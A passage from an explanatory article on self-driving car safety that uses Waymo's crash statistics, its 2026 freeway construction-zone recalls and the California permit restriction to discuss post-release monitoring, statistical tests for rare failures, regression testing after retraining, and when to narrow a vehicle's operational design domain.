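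Waymo accepts that empty cars explain part of the benefit but thinks they are unlikely to explain all of it, because the injury counts include people outside the car. The newer data support this view. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% below the benchmark, and whether a Waymo has passengers doesn't affect how badly it injures a pedestrian.

The group also noted that about 80% of Waymo's crashes are rear-end impacts, compared with about 30% for human drivers nationally. In Waymo's latest data, rear-end crashes with injuries were 48% below the benchmark and intersection crashes with injuries were 96% below it, so rear-end crashes make up a larger share of the remainder despite their lower rate. The smaller improvement still deserves investigation, because unexpected braking by a driverless car could cause some rear-end crashes.

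Shaun Kildare, the group's research director, called Waymo's mileage "a drop in the bucket" beside the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drove in 2023. This is a weak objection for injuries, because chance could not plausibly explain the difference between 182 crashes and 1,023. But it is a good objection for deaths, because at the national rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, human drivers would be involved in only about three deaths over Waymo's distance.

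The figures also leave out dangerous or disruptive behaviour that does not end in a crash. Hawkins gives the example of a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin.

### The construction zones that Waymo kept entering

Waymo's freeway problems in 2026 led to two recalls and several fixes. NHTSA's report on the June recall of 3,871 vehicles describes the incidents in April and May. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) use the November recall documents to describe the later incidents.

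| Date | Incidents | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six times, cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix | Limited freeway driving until it had improved how it identified and responded to closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Limited freeway driving again, then updated the software in June |
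| October 1 to November 6 | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes | Updated the software on November 6 to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| November 9 | Three cars entered lanes closed off with cones | Stopped driverless freeway trips while it works on a fix |

The June software was a substantial change. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made its remote staff better able to help. The company began returning cars to freeways on June 25.

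The dangerous behaviour therefore returned after every fix that allowed freeway driving to continue. Poor recognition of closures may have played a part each time. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise closure signs. In the Bay Area, according to NHTSA's report, the system may have either failed to recognise the zone or put too much weight on avoiding something else. For the autumn incidents, Wilkins quotes a finding that the cars were "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. This is the same general weakness, but the finding does not show whether the same software flaw caused it. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November one also covers the sixth.

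It is unclear from the incident counts whether the June update helped. There were 13 incidents in about five weeks of spring and 11 in about six weeks of autumn. The rate per mile would have fallen by more than half if Waymo's freeway mileage had doubled in between, but there would be little sign of improvement if mileage had stayed the same.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit on November 11. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrective action, Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The decision was also based on a November 6 incident in which a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them. It called the episodes "largely isolated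 incidents", Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Waymo says that none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or injury. This is somewhat reassuring, but even 11 independent entries without a collision are compatible with a 24% chance of a collision on each entry. The regulator acted on the danger to road workers without waiting for a crash, and the second acceptance rule should work the same way. The 82% figure is not evidence of safety here because its human benchmark excludes freeways.

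School buses are a clearer test of the two rules, because the cars meet them on the city streets that the comparison covers. A fleet can have a lower injury rate than human drivers and still repeatedly break a rule that protects children. In December 2025, Waymo recalled cars that stopped for a school bus but could move off while its red lights were still flashing. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is now examining whether the fix failed, since most of the known violations happened after Waymo said the fix had been deployed.

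The second November recall also concerned a weakness in memory, which contributed to the Tempe crash. A Waymo obeyed a police officer directing traffic, but something then blocked its view of the officer and a collision followed. Like the closed-lane recall, it covered all 4,488 vehicles, which Waymo had finished updating on November 6, before filing.

### What to log after release

Crashes are too rare to be the main warning sign. Engineers should also log:

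- late detections, with the distance at which the system first reported each pedestrian
- hard braking, near misses and traffic violations
- disagreements between sensors, and objects whose labels keep changing
- alarms from run-time monitors, fallback stops and requests for remote help
- entries into closed lanes, floodwater or other places outside the operational design domain (ODD)

Each record needs the software version, location, weather and sensor data from before and after the event. Engineers also need to know how often the cars handled the same situation correctly. Eleven wrong entries into closed lanes would indicate a much higher failure rate if the fleet had passed 100 closed lanes than if it had passed 100,000.

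A car cannot flag a mistake that its software doesn't recognise. If it treats a closed lane as open, it may record the trip as uneventful. People outside the car can catch mistakes too, as when another driver filmed the Waymo that tried to pass the highway patrol. Companies therefore need to check a random sample of ordinary driving and make it easy for police, road workers and passengers to report problems.

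### A rare event or a new weakness

Suppose tests led engineers to expect one closed-lane entry per 10 million freeway miles. The fleet then drives 8 million miles in a month, so they expect $\mu = 0.8$ entries, but it logs three. If entries are independent, the probability of at least three is

$$P(N\ge 3)=1-e^{-\mu}\Big(1+\mu+\frac{\mu^2}{2}\Big)\approx 4.7\%$$

This is suspicious but not conclusive. A company that tracks 100 kinds of event could get several such results every month by chance.

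The calculation also changes if all three cars entered the same closure on the same night. They are then evidence of one difficult closure, and the probability of at least one such closure is 55%. But the repetition is also worrying because it suggests that any car in the fleet would make the same mistake there, as seven of Waymo's cars did in the Bay Area on one day in May.

Engineers can learn more by replaying the event in simulation with slightly different cone spacing, light and traffic. If the system fails in most versions, it has a weakness that needs fixing, even if the fleet has encountered the situation only once. If it fails in one version in a thousand, the original event was probably an unlucky combination of conditions. Zoox recalled its whole fleet after a single car drove into smoke.

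Similar reasoning applies after a fix. If a weakness used to cause three separate incidents a month, a month without incidents gives 95% confidence that the rate has fallen, because the chance of such a month at the old rate is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. This assumes that the cars still encounter as many closures of the same kinds. Even if the rate has fallen, the weakness may remain. The incidents in Waymo's November recall began on October 1, more than three months after its cars started returning to freeways.

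### Retraining without losing old abilities

Retraining a network to fix one weakness can make it forget something else, so engineers repeat old tests, called regression tests, on each new version. Suppose engineers add many recordings of construction zones to a pedestrian detector's training data, then test the old and new versions on the same 100,000 difficult encounters:

| Condition | Encounters | Missed by old version | Missed by new version |
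|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 60,000 | 120 | 60 |
| Darkness | 25,000 | 150 | 90 |
| Rain | 12,000 | 96 | 72 |
| Fog | 3,000 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 100,000 | 396 | 282 |

The new version misses 29% fewer pedestrians overall but twice as many in fog, possibly because the new recordings, mostly made in clear weather, reduced fog's share of the training data.

Engineers can check whether the drop in pedestrian detection in fog is due to chance by comparing the two versions encounter by encounter. Suppose the new version detects 8 pedestrians that the old one missed but misses 38 that the old one detected. If the versions were equally good, those 46 differences would split roughly evenly, and a split as uneven as 38 to 8 would be very unlikely.

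The release rule should therefore set a limit for each condition, and engineers should reject a version that exceeds any of them. They can then add older fog recordings to the training data and try again. They should also turn every serious failure on the road into a permanent regression test, with several variations so that the network cannot pass by memorising one scene.

A new version that passes its tests can first run in "shadow mode", in which it processes live sensor data while the old version drives, and engineers compare the two. Shadow mode is good at revealing missed objects but not at showing how the new version's driving would change the situation. Engineers then install the new version in a small part of the fleet and keep the old one ready in case they need it.

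Testing the network alone is not enough, because a rule elsewhere in the software can cause a similar conflict. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on the school buses, mentions features that keep Waymo's cars from blocking priority vehicles. If those features made the cars move off too early, behaviour that is sensible in one situation caused a violation in another.

### When to narrow the ODD

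A company should narrow the operational design domain (ODD) when a weakness could cause serious harm and it cannot yet show that a fix works. The new boundary has to be one the car can recognise. Freeways are on the map, so a company can reliably keep its cars off them. Closed lanes are harder to avoid because road crews can move cones at any time, and a list of planned closures will miss emergency ones. Banning all freeway trips also rules out trips with no lane closures, but it doesn't depend on the car recognising a closed lane, which is what it failed to do.

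Weather limits are less reliable. The Atlanta flood trapped a Waymo before the company's restrictions took effect. Restrictions also have drawbacks, because some passengers will travel with a human driver instead, and longer trips on city streets expose the cars to more pedestrians and intersections.

Widening the ODD again should require evidence about the condition that caused the problem. California wants proof that Waymo's system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but Potter reports no timetable for a decision. To show with 95% confidence that the cars wrongly enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent closures without a mistake. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, who can prevent a wrong entry from injuring a road worker. Waymo should count each such intervention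 as a failure.
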